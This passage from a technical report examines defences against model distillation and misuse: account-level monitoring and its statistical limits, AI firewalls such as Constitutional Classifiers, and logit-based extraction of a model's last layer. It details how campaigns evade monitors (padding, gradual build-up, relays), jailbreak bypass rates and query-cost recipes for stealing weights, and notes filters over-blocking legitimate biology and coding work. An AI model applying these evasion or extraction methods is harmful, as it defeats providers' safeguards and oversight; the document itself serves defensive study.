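| Nothing (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |

All three versions caught plain campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, including in repeat tests that used a second language model for the fingerprints or larger groups of accounts. The hollowed version caught padded campaigns in 50% to 57% of weeks in the main setting, depending on which prompts Khilar drew. It caught them in 89% of weeks with the second language model and 96% with the larger groups.

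The false alarm rate was nearly twice the 1% target. In the main setting, the false alarms came from only two or three of the 17 weeks, so the long-run rate could be quite different. The hollowed version still did much better than earlier methods that Khilar tried on the development weeks. One of these, the detector from *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compares the overall mix of queries in a period with normal traffic. It caught 60% of plain campaigns in those weeks but raised false alarms 11.6% of the time.

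An alarm identifies only some of the accounts in a campaign. In the development weeks, at least 94% of the accounts that the two-scale version flagged were colluders, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the colluders. An attacker could also steer the original version towards a few sacrificial accounts by giving them the most distinctive queries, though the hollowed version resisted this.

Detection fell more when Khilar built a campaign up gradually over the eight weeks before the test, so that its traffic became part of what the monitor treated as normal. The hollowed version's detection rate dropped from 98% to 32%, and the multi-outlier version's from 89% to zero. A 1% threshold is the score that only the top 1% of past periods exceed, so once more than 1% of those periods contain the campaign, the campaign's own scores can determine the threshold. In the development weeks, comparing traffic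 with a reference from before the build-up recovered part of the loss for the two-scale version, raising its detection rate from 12% to 44%, but with 5.2% false alarms.

### When the colluders are rare

Colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests, but their share in a real service would be far lower. When Khilar tried shares of 0.4% to 2.5%, no version had both a usable false-alarm rate and a good chance of catching the campaign.

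To study why, Khilar kept the campaign at 50 accounts and added more ordinary accounts from different weeks. The table gives detection rates at thresholds chosen, after seeing the test data, to produce exactly 1% false alarms. A provider could not set thresholds this way, so the figures are optimistic.

| Accounts | Share of colluders | Two-scale, plain campaign | Multi-outlier, plain campaign | Multi-outlier, padded campaign |
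|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

The two-scale version failed because it picked the wrong group. When Khilar gave it the colluding accounts, their score exceeded the threshold at every size. Examining more groups solved much of this problem, but the best threshold a provider could have set for the multi-outlier version gave 5% false alarms in the larger populations. The test was also probably too easy, because combining accounts from different weeks removes much of the coordination among innocent users.

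Dividing the accounts into smaller groups doesn't help. With 100,000 accounts in groups of 250, most of the 400 groups would contain at most one colluder, leaving no pair of colluders to compare. All 352 of Khilar's tests with one colluder per group failed.

Query monitoring works much better if the provider already knows part of the campaign, perhaps from payment records. Given 30% of the colluders, Khilar recovered 96% to 100% of them by adding the accounts most similar to those already known. This test also used favourable thresholds, and it assumed the provider knew how many accounts to look for.

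Anthropic said in October 2026 that early evidence suggested its new methods had reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The figure covers several measures together, so it doesn't show how much monitoring contributed. A provider also has more information than Khilar did, including full account histories and the model's answers.

### Why ordinary users set the limit

Innocent users often act alike, so a monitor that looks for unusual groups will always find some. Suppose it scores every group and raises an alarm when the week's highest score exceeds a threshold. To keep the false-alarm rate at α, the threshold must be high enough that the highest-scoring innocent group exceeds it in only a fraction α of weeks. An extraction campaign that scores below this level, which Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier, goes undetected.

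The barrier can change over time, so a provider has to keep measuring its own traffic. Khilar compared the strongest shared pattern in real traffic with the strongest one after shuffling queries among accounts. With the same language model, the real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one in the development weeks and 2.22 times as strong in the later test.

A monitor may raise false alarms in at most a fraction α of ordinary weeks. If a campaign behaves exactly like an innocent group that appears in a fraction π of those weeks, no such monitor can catch it in more than α/π of the weeks it runs. Even if every false alarm falls in a week with the innocent group, the alarm rate in those weeks is at most α/π, and the same limit applies to the campaign because it looks the same. With α = 1% and π = 20%, the monitor catches the campaign at most 5% of the time. If π is less than α,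 the bound exceeds 100% and places no limit on detection.

When a campaign differs slightly from innocent traffic, a monitor can collect evidence over several weeks. Let D be the relative entropy between the weekly scores with and without the campaign, which measures how much evidence an average week adds on a logarithmic scale. The best possible test then needs about

ln(1/α)/D weeks.

For α = 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so detection takes about nine weeks if D is 0.5 and about 46 weeks if the attacker disguises the campaign and reduces D to 0.1. The calculation assumes independent weeks and a known distribution of scores. With the history Khilar had, a practical version that makes fewer assumptions can gain at most about 2.24 units of evidence a week, so it needs three weeks to catch even an obvious campaign.

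### About 51 extra questions in twelve weeks

The same reasoning gives a limit on how many useful answers a hidden campaign can collect. Suppose a fraction p of ordinary queries fall within the subject the attacker wants, and the attacker raises this to c. The hardest campaign to detect keeps ordinary users' prompts and changes only the proportions. Each query then adds this much evidence on average:

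d = c ln(c/p) + (1−c) ln((1−c)/(1−p)).

When c is close to p, this is approximately (c−p)²/(2p(1−p)). If the attacker sends n queries in total, including m more useful ones than ordinary users would send, then c−p = m/n. Multiplying by n gives total evidence of about m²/(2p(1−p)n). To stay hidden, the attacker must keep this below ln(1/α), so

m ≤ √(2p(1−p) · n · ln(1/α)).

Khilar measured p at 1.48% for mathematics. An attacker sending 1,640 queries a week for twelve weeks sends n = 19,680. With α = 1%, the quantity under the root is 2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605, or about 2,640, and its square root is about 51. Ordinary users sending the same number of queries would ask roughly 291 mathematics questions, so the attacker could ask roughly 342. Sending four times as many queries would only double the 51 extra questions.

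This limit assumes an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch. Khilar's monitors performed far worse. In the campaign of real prompts, half of the queries, about 820 a week, were about mathematics. By the formula, each query adds 1.42 units of evidence, so the ideal monitor would need about four queries to catch the campaign. Only the hollowed version caught it at all, and it did so in 4% of weeks, little more than its false-alarm rate. Much of the gap probably comes from not knowing which accounts to watch.

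Khilar also calculated a limit for a monitor that can recognise users who mostly ask about mathematics but doesn't know which of them are colluding. If such users make up 0.25% of 100,000 accounts, an attacker could add about 14 accounts that imitate them for twelve weeks. Each would send 33 queries a week, for a total of about 5,500, more than half of them on mathematics. That is far more than 51, but the prompts would still have to look exactly like those of real mathematics users.

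### What hiding costs the attacker

Khilar also measured how much each campaign improved the small student model mentioned earlier, SmolLM2-360M. It has 360 million parameters and initially solved 3.5% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The table shows its improvement after training on 3,000 queries and answers.

| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Share of the plain campaign's gain |
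|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.4 | 100% |
| Padded | 7.6 | 73% |
| Problems rewritten to sound like real users | 4.4 | 42% |
| Real prompts, half of them on mathematics | 2.2 | 21% |

The last two campaigns evaded every version of the monitor, and padding evaded every version except the hollowed one. Padding's only drawback for the attacker was that it used up queries, so the student learned about as much from a padded campaign as from a plain one half its size.

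For the third campaign, Khilar had a language model rewrite 5,000 problems in the style of WildChat users, but only 7.9% of them passed as real prompts when tested with a classifier. Khilar then selected from the rewritten problems, with repeats, to match real prompts as closely as possible. The resulting campaign was only as varied as a set of about 151 different problems, which limited what the student could learn. The rewriting model had 1.5 billion parameters, and a leading model in 2026 would probably write more convincing prompts.

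The 42% figure is therefore weak evidence about large campaigns. It comes from one small student and one benchmark, with two training runs per campaign. The answers came from datasets and old chat logs instead of a live model. Khilar tested the student on 400 problems, so a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers.

Hiding the extraction may also not reduce what the student model learns if it already has most of the skill. A model with 500 million parameters gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics queries and no more from 900, apparently because it only had to learn the expected form of answer. Padding made no measurable difference. The same might be true for a company distilling an ability that its model already partly has.

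Detection can also come too late. At 1,640 queries a week, the monitor caught plain campaigns at the end of the first week, when the student had already gained 8.8 points. The best hidden campaign gained half as much with nearly twice as many queries. An attacker who can replace banned accounts cheaply may prefer to work openly and start again after each ban.

According to Khilar, *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* similarly found that an attacker could make detection less likely by choosing queries carefully, but that the copy's accuracy then fell from 76.4% to about 67%.

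### Honest benchmarks and relays

A company choosing a model may run a standard set of test questions through several accounts. Khilar simulated this with GSM8K questions sent from ten accounts, and the monitor raised an alarm about as often as it did for distillation. Distillation and this kind of testing both involve many questions on a subject that ordinary users seldom ask about. A test covering many subjects raised an alarm in only 2% to 7% of weeks. A provider that banned accounts automatically after an alarm would therefore ban some customers who were only testing the model, and Khilar recommends human review.

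Relays such as Moonshot's present the opposite problem, because their traffic can look too ordinary. The attackers in Khilar's experiments ran short of prompts that were both useful and realistic, but a relay's customers supply them constantly. If those requests have the same pattern as the provider's own traffic, π is close to one and the chance of detection is little more than the false-alarm rate.

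Real relays may be less perfect, because one account may carry conversations from several unrelated people, or the operator may forward only the most valuable requests. Khilar did not simulate relays, so this work does not show whether a monitor could use such differences. Other campaigns are much easier to recognise. For example, Alibaba's accounts used one fixed prompt, which allowed Anthropic to link them.

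A provider can also test a suspicion by slowing down the suspected group of accounts at randomly chosen times and checking whether work moves to other accounts. Because the times are random, a consistent response is good evidence that the accounts are connected. In Khilar's simulations, this test caught every campaign that moved its work while some of its accounts were still outside the suspected group. But in 82% to 98% of runs it also flagged an honest team that shared its work among accounts, and the test took twelve weeks.

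### Timing as a supplement

The timing of requests can also be evidence of extraction, regardless of their content. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies the software that assigns each request to an account. Suppose eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program waits for an answer before sending its next request through the next account on the list. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and neighbouring accounts on the list tend to be busy together. The number of busy accounts hardly changes, because each program starts a new request soon after finishing the last.

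One test for coordination among accounts counts the requests each has in progress over time, then divides the variance of the total by the sum of the individual accounts' variances. The ratio is about one for unrelated accounts and lower for accounts that take turns, because one becomes busy as another becomes free.

This method is most useful for extending a list of known suspects. Given 20% of a group's accounts and 20 minutes of traffic, it ranked a random remaining member above a random outsider 92% to 100% of the time. The tests covered several types of dispatching software and up to 3,069 real accounts from a commercial service. In that service's logs, Khilar also found two apparent relays, with 46 and 56 accounts, that seemed to rotate requests among their accounts in order. Without known suspects, the method failed to find the test groups that Khilar had added to the same logs.

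Timing, like other links between accounts, cannot reveal the purpose of the requests. A company that spreads one queue of work over ten accounts produces the same pattern. An attacker can also avoid the pattern by giving each program its own account. This doesn't slow the attacker when rate limits are loose, but when limits were tight and the attacker could run few programs at once, it cut completed requests to 55–61% of the normal rate. A strict cap on each account can therefore make a campaign easier to detect even if it doesn't stop it, because an attacker who wants full speed has to rotate accounts.

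## Firewalls on requests and answers

Someone who wants a single dangerous answer may never send enough queries for a monitor to notice a pattern. The provider therefore needs a firewall to recognise the dangerous request or answer itself, usually within seconds.

### Matching traffic and reading meaning

The name "firewall" covers two different products. A web application firewall sits in front of a website or API and inspects each incoming message as network traffic. It checks the sender's address, the message's size, the technical data attached to it and the characters it contains against a list of rules. A rule might block messages containing code that attackers use to break into databases, or an address that has tried to log in a thousand times in a minute. The firewall usually runs at the edge of the network, often on another company's machines, so it can reject a message before the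 provider spends money on running a model.

An AI firewall classifies prompts and answers by their meaning. A web application firewall would let through a plain-English request for help making a nerve agent because the request looks like ordinary traffic, but it might block a programmer who pastes in database code and asks what it does. An AI firewall should make the opposite decision in both cases, but it is slower and more expensive because it needs a model to read the text.

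What an AI firewall can recognise depends on what it reads and when.

| Filter | When it runs | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Web application firewall | Before the request reaches the model | Address, size, technical data, character patterns |
| Input classifier | Before the model answers | The prompt, usually with the conversation so far |
| Output classifier | While the model writes | The answer alone |
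| Exchange classifier | Before and while the model writes | The answer together with the prompt |
| Activation probe | While the model writes | The model's internal calculations |
| Log review | After the answer | Many exchanges, sometimes from many accounts |

A filter that runs while the model writes can stop an answer partway through, but the user keeps whatever the service has already sent. If the service checks the complete answer before sending any of it, it avoids this problem but delays answers for everyone.

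### Where to set the threshold

A classifier typically gives each exchange a score, and the provider blocks those above a threshold. Suppose that refusing an innocent request costs C and answering a harmful one costs H. If a request has probability p of being harmful, blocking it is the cheaper choice when pH > (1−p)C, which rearranges to

p > C/(C+H).

If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the provider should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all requests close to that threshold are innocent.

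Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin offers some protection against bypasses, because a user who gets only slightly past the threshold mostly gets harmless requests through.

The table shows how the trade-off works for an invented service that receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful.

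| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Innocent requests blocked | Harmful share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 99%, false-alarm rate 1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Middle: catches 95%, false-alarm rate 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Loose: catches 80%, false-alarm rate 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44% |

The middle setting blocks more than ten innocent requests for every harmful one, even though it sounds accurate, because harmful requests are so rare. If only ten of the million requests were harmful, fewer than 1% of the blocked requests would be harmful. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches four more harmful requests and blocks 9,000 more innocent ones, or 2,250 for each additional harmful request caught. That may be worthwhile for blocking requests about biological weapons, but not for blocking rude jokes. At any of these settings, a single blocked request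 is poor grounds for closing an account.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the best-documented AI firewall, which was developed at Anthropic. It is based on a constitution, a list of written rules for what users may and may not ask. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining school chemistry but forbid helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes thousands of examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers, which software then translates and rephrases. The firewall's classifiers learn from these examples, so the provider can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new data.

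The 2025 system had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. After each token of an answer, the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the service stopped sending text if the estimate exceeded a threshold. Because the service couldn't undo a stop, the classifier was increasingly scored during training on its highest estimate so far rather than its latest one.

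Sharma and colleagues had people try to break an early version. They invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours of work. No participant obtained answers to all ten questions, even counting answers with only half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

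However, this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so no provider could have sold it. The test also exposed an error in the software around the classifiers, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons, and tested it automatically with kinds of attack prompts that were absent from the classifiers' training data. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the system needed 23.7% more computation. When the researchers applied the same improved methods to the wider set of weapons, the false-alarm rate was about 1.74%.

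The human test therefore used a different system from the one with the low refusal rate. A fixed set of attacks is also easier to defend against than people who adapt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty on the first generation, although the paper on that generation reports none. The jailbreak may come from a later public challenge.

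### The 2026 successor

The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers judged prompts and answers separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that this could miss harmful answers that look innocent without the prompt that gives their words meaning. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt but cost 50% more to run.

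To reduce the cost, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the expensive one for a decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computing but doesn't inconvenience the user, so the provider can set the first threshold low. According to the paper, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics instead of attempted attacks.

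In the final system, the first stage is a probe. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model has already computed the activations, so this costs almost nothing. Training uses the average score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word is unlikely to trigger the probe. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores:

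z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

The combination worked better than either part alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. In a month-long shadow trial, the system scored real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries.

Testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions. In the table, a bypass is serious if a single method produced answers to at least six of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

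| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious bypasses | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage classifier | 28 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in computing. If the first generation added 23.7% to computing, 3.5% of that increase is about 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

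The fall in refusals is harder to judge. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%. But the drop is only about a third when measured against the rebuilt first generation, which refused 0.073%. The 0.38% also came from a small sample of conversations and a filter for chemical weapons alone, while the 0.05% came from a month of individual queries.

The evidence that the final system is harder to bypass is weaker than it looks in the table, because the counts are so small. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious bypasses. A system no better than the first would yield one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards between tests.

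No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. The UK government says its AI Security Institute could bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. However, Computer Weekly reports that the time needed to find a universal method rose from minutes to several hours across generations of models.

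### Filters on current models

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, and Anthropic said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That rate isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If each query has an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a filter, a session of 100 queries has a 4.9% chance of at least one interruption. The Fable 5 filters also cover more subjects, so the two rates can't be used to judge which system is more accurate.

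The launch version of Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost all biology questions. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with help from outside experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the changes reduced biology interventions by about 85%. Users can now get help with lab results or biology homework, but the filter still catches professional work in areas such as virology and drug design. In those areas, a request from someone developing a treatment often looks the same as one from someone developing a weapon.

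Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that cybersecurity interventions per session fell again in September, by about 60%, for users of its coding tool. The drop doesn't measure accuracy alone, because Anthropic also changed the rules to let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model is still not allowed to search compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. The classifiers flagged every harmful example in one of Anthropic's own tests, but that test measured which subjects they cover. Anthropic tests their resistance to deliberate evasion separately.

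Tightening a filter can also disrupt legitimate use. To stop the bypass that Amazon researchers had reported, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked it in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said such interruptions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. Fable 5.2, released in November, is cheaper but keeps strong filters on both subjects, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

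### Permitted answers that add up

Even a classifier that judges every individual answer correctly can't guarantee that forbidden knowledge stays secret. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), by Glukhov and colleagues, starts from the premise that people can infer some dangerous knowledge from other facts. Many of those facts also have legitimate uses, so a provider that wants to serve honest customers has to release them. An attacker can choose which facts to ask for and combine the answers privately.

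Glukhov and colleagues conclude that a defence has to limit what the answers reveal together. Information theory gives a simple version of such a limit. Let A be the forbidden knowledge and Y₁ to Yₖ the answers. The information that the answers carry about A is the sum of what each one adds to those before it:

I(A; Y₁, …, Yₖ) = I(A; Y₁) + I(A; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(A; Yₖ | Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁).

If no answer adds more than ε bits of information about a secret, k answers reveal at most kε bits. Identifying which of 1,024 equally likely procedures works takes 10 bits, so at 0.1 bits per answer, 100 answers could be enough. To keep the total from 100 answers to at most one bit, the provider would have to limit each one to 0.01 bits.

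This makes the query budget relevant again, since a cap of B answers would limit the leak to Bε. But using ten accounts would raise that limit tenfold. Lowering ε instead makes answers vaguer for everyone, including an honest chemist who needs the same fact. Glukhov and colleagues argue that any proper defence will make the service somewhat less useful to such users.

The argument doesn't show how often people succeed this way. The attacker has to know which questions to ask and how to fit the answers together, and someone who can do that may need the AI model less. Sharma and colleagues make a related point with a simple mathematical model of a long procedure. Their best participant got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten, so they assume a 60% chance of a fully detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting full detail at all ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They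 call the mathematical model illustrative. It assumes that the steps are independent, and an attacker might manage with partial answers at some of them.

### A filter weaker than its model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), by Ball and colleagues, proves a different limit, based on computing power. It considers a filter that sits outside the model, sees only the text going in and out, and has less computing power than the model, as it must if filtering is to add little computation. The proof also relies on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, that certain puzzles take at least a known amount of work to solve.

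Under these premises, a harmful request can be hidden inside a puzzle that the model can solve but the filter can't. The filter can't distinguish it from a harmless request hidden the same way, so it must either let both through or block both. Ball and colleagues show that models exist for which no efficient prompt filter works, and that filtering answers can face similar barriers.

This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that any particular commercial model would solve such puzzles for an attacker, or that a filter misses a large share of the harmful requests people send. A provider could also block every prompt that its filter can't read. That would inconvenience customers who send unusual data, but there may be few of them.

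The premises fit some filters better than others. A separate classifier that adds 1% or even 24% to the computation required is clearly weaker than the model it protects. An activation probe is weaker still, but it falls outside the proof because it reads the model's internal calculations. If the model has to work out what a request means to answer it, some trace of that meaning may appear in the activations. Anthropic says that attackers find these internal signals much harder to manipulate than the final answer. The proof leaves open whether probes work.

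### Watching conversations and accounts

A provider can detect some misuse that a single exchange doesn't reveal by examining several exchanges from the same account together. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to someone assembling a forbidden procedure, and that such an account is three times as likely as an honest one to ask each of this person's questions. After one question, the chance that the account is harmful is about 0.03%. Ten independent questions multiply the original odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, raising the chance to about 86%.

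The real gain would be smaller, because a user's questions are rarely independent. A student who asks one question about toxins will probably ask another. The attacker can also spread the ten questions over ten accounts, which leaves each account at 0.03% unless the provider links them.

Cunningham and colleagues found that letting the classifier read both sides of an exchange roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious bypasses, but that estimate rests on only two bypasses in the improved system. Khilar's tests of monitoring across accounts concerned extraction campaigns with thousands of queries, so they are less informative about someone collecting the parts of one dangerous answer, who might need a few dozen.

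Counting flags alone works badly for busy customers. A customer who sends 100 innocent queries a day to a filter with a 0.05% false-alarm rate can expect 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. If the provider suspended every account with two or more, it would suspend about 44% of such customers each month. False alarms would probably concentrate among chemists and security researchers, so the provider needs to examine what the flagged exchanges have in common.

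The provider must also store exchanges to look for patterns across them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began storing all traffic to the model for 30 days, including traffic through cloud companies, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. An attacker who asks one question a week would never have more than five in those logs. In the example above, the chance that the account is harmful would rise to only about 2.4% after five questions.

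Many businesses don't want a provider to store their data. Anthropic responded in September with a system that keeps the data on cloud machines controlled by the customer, where automated checks can still look for misuse. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. This protects confidential work, but a customer that was misusing the model would be reviewing its own conduct. Until the system is available, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any data retention, which gives Anthropic less to examine across requests.

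### What a refusal gives away

A visible refusal can itself reveal information. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Debenedetti and colleagues, studies how filters and other parts of an AI service can leak private data. Some services block a model from repeating its training data word for word. If a user gets the model to produce a particular passage and the filter blocks it, the user learns that the passage was probably in the training data. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that such a filter could reveal secret keys from the training data even if the model had not memorised them.

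The size of the leak depends on what triggers the filter. For a secret of 32 characters, each with 16 possible values, an attacker may need up to 16³² guesses if the filter reacts only to a complete match, which is too many to try. If the filter reacts to each correct character in turn, 512 guesses (16 × 32) are always enough. A provider can reduce this leak by keeping secrets out of the training data.

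Filters on queries can also leak information. If a detector compares each new query with all other users' stored queries and blocks it for being too similar to one of them, the block may reveal what another customer asked.

Hiding the filter would reduce these leaks, but it would also mislead honest customers. Fable 5 originally had a hidden safeguard against requests related to developing leading language models. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Customers who don't know that a filter has intervened may take a deliberately limited answer for the best the model can do, instead of rephrasing the request, complaining or using another model.

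## Withholding probabilities and reasoning

A provider that can't tell which customers are copying its model can still include less information in every answer. An attacker can't avoid this by opening more accounts. AI companies have withheld the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens and the reasoning it writes before it answers.

### How probabilities reveal a model's width

To choose each token, a language model computes a hidden state h, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. It then multiplies h by a large table of weights W, its last layer, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary:

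z = Wh.

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. In early 2024 several APIs returned the log probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's score. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the two features together to recover the last layer of commercial models.

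Their argument relies on z being much longer than h. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while h has only 4,000 entries, so every possible z is a combination of the 4,000 columns of W. If an attacker stacks the outputs for n prompts side by side in a table Q, and H is the table of hidden states behind them, then Q = WH and

rank(Q) ≤ d.

Here d is the hidden dimension, the number of entries in h. The rank of Q is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a sum of multiples of the others.

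For example, a tiny model with a hidden dimension of two and a vocabulary of four tokens could have a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1).

| Prompt | Hidden state h (secret) | Output z (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3, 2, −5) |

The output for C is twice the output for A minus the output for B. The output for any further prompt is also a linear combination of the outputs for A and B, so the attacker learns that the hidden dimension is two.

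The outputs also reveal the last layer, W, up to a linear transformation. The outputs for A and B, placed side by side, form a table with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5), which is W multiplied by an unknown two-by-two table. The outputs alone can't determine W exactly, because doubling its first column and halving the first entry of every h would leave every z the same. Carlini and colleagues proved that exact recovery is impossible for transformers with residual connections, which nearly all large language models have.

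Real outputs contain rounding errors, so the attacker can't count independent columns exactly. Carlini and colleagues instead computed singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes to Q, and looked for the point where they suddenly drop. On five of six openly available models, this method gave the hidden dimension to within one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which they found 757 instead of 768, apparently because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

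### From five probabilities to a whole layer

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned every token's score, so they had to reconstruct the complete lists. Suppose a service returns the five most likely tokens. Adding the same large bias to four chosen tokens lifts them into the top five, alongside the token that would otherwise have come first. Apart from the known bias, the differences between the five log probabilities equal the differences between the scores, so each query yields four new scores.

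For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one complete list takes 12,500 queries at this rate. A model with a hidden dimension of 1,024 requires at least that many lists, or 12.8 million queries. That would take 53 hours at 4,000 requests a minute, the current limit on Anthropic's lowest standard tier. The queries can be very short, which keeps them cheap.

Carlini and colleagues paid less than $20 to extract the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, confirming that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. For the more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found only the hidden dimension, for under $200, and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. Finding the dimension is cheaper because the attacker needs scores for only slightly more tokens than there are dimensions. OpenAI approved the extraction in advance and confirmed that it had worked, and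 the researchers then deleted the data.

A stolen last layer is too small a part of a large model to build a competing product from. In LLaMA 65B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a hidden dimension of 8,192, it contains about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. But the hidden dimension gives a rough idea of a model's total size, which OpenAI and Google had kept secret. Carlini and colleagues also thought later attacks might recover more.

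### What the providers took away

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the warning to block the attack or make it more expensive. The cheap version works only if the bias a user sets changes the reported probabilities. A provider can block it by reporting the probabilities from before the bias is applied, or by refusing requests that both set a bias and ask for probabilities.

If a service hid the probabilities but accepted a bias and always returned the most likely token, an attacker could still infer information about them. The attacker would search for the bias at which a chosen token just overtakes the top one. Each query halves the remaining range, so 20 queries narrow a range of 200 to about 0.0002. Carlini and colleagues also analysed this kind of service, as a form APIs might take in future.

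Without probabilities or a bias, the attacker has to send the same prompt repeatedly and count how often each token comes back. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.0001 takes about 25 million samples, since 0.25/0.0001² = 25 million. The attack would need estimates like this for thousands of tokens on each of more than a thousand prompts, which makes it impractical.

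Withholding probabilities also harms honest customers. A company that uses a model to sort letters into 20 categories might send a letter to staff whenever the model gives its first choice a probability below 90%. Without access to probabilities, the company can only estimate them by repeating the question and counting the answers. To estimate a probability of 10% with a standard error of two percentage points, it would have to pay for 225 answers instead of one. A ban on combining probabilities with biases would harm honest customers much less. The company could still read the top probabilities, and another customer could still use a bias to keep certain words out of its answers. The ban would mainly affect researchers who want the exact probability of an unlikely token, because they could no longer use a bias to raise that token into the list of top probabilities.

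These restrictions do little to stop distillation, because a student model can learn from text alone. Distillers have more to gain from the reasoning.

### Why reasoning traces are valuable

A model solving a difficult problem may write thousands of tokens of working before a one-line answer. A student model trained on this working, rather than on the answer alone, can imitate each step, including how the teacher model found and corrected its mistakes. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, by Xu, Robey and colleagues, gives the better and denser training signal as one reason distilling a model is easier than training one from scratch.

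OpenAI measured the difference in an experiment published with its November 2026 report, *Combatting adversarial distillation*. A model of the same class as its flagship GPT-6 Astra did programming and defensive security work. Two student models started from the same model. One trained on the reasoning summaries that users can see, and the other on the full traces. Both then had a short period of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. The table gives their scores on two tests of cybersecurity skill, as reported by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

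| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
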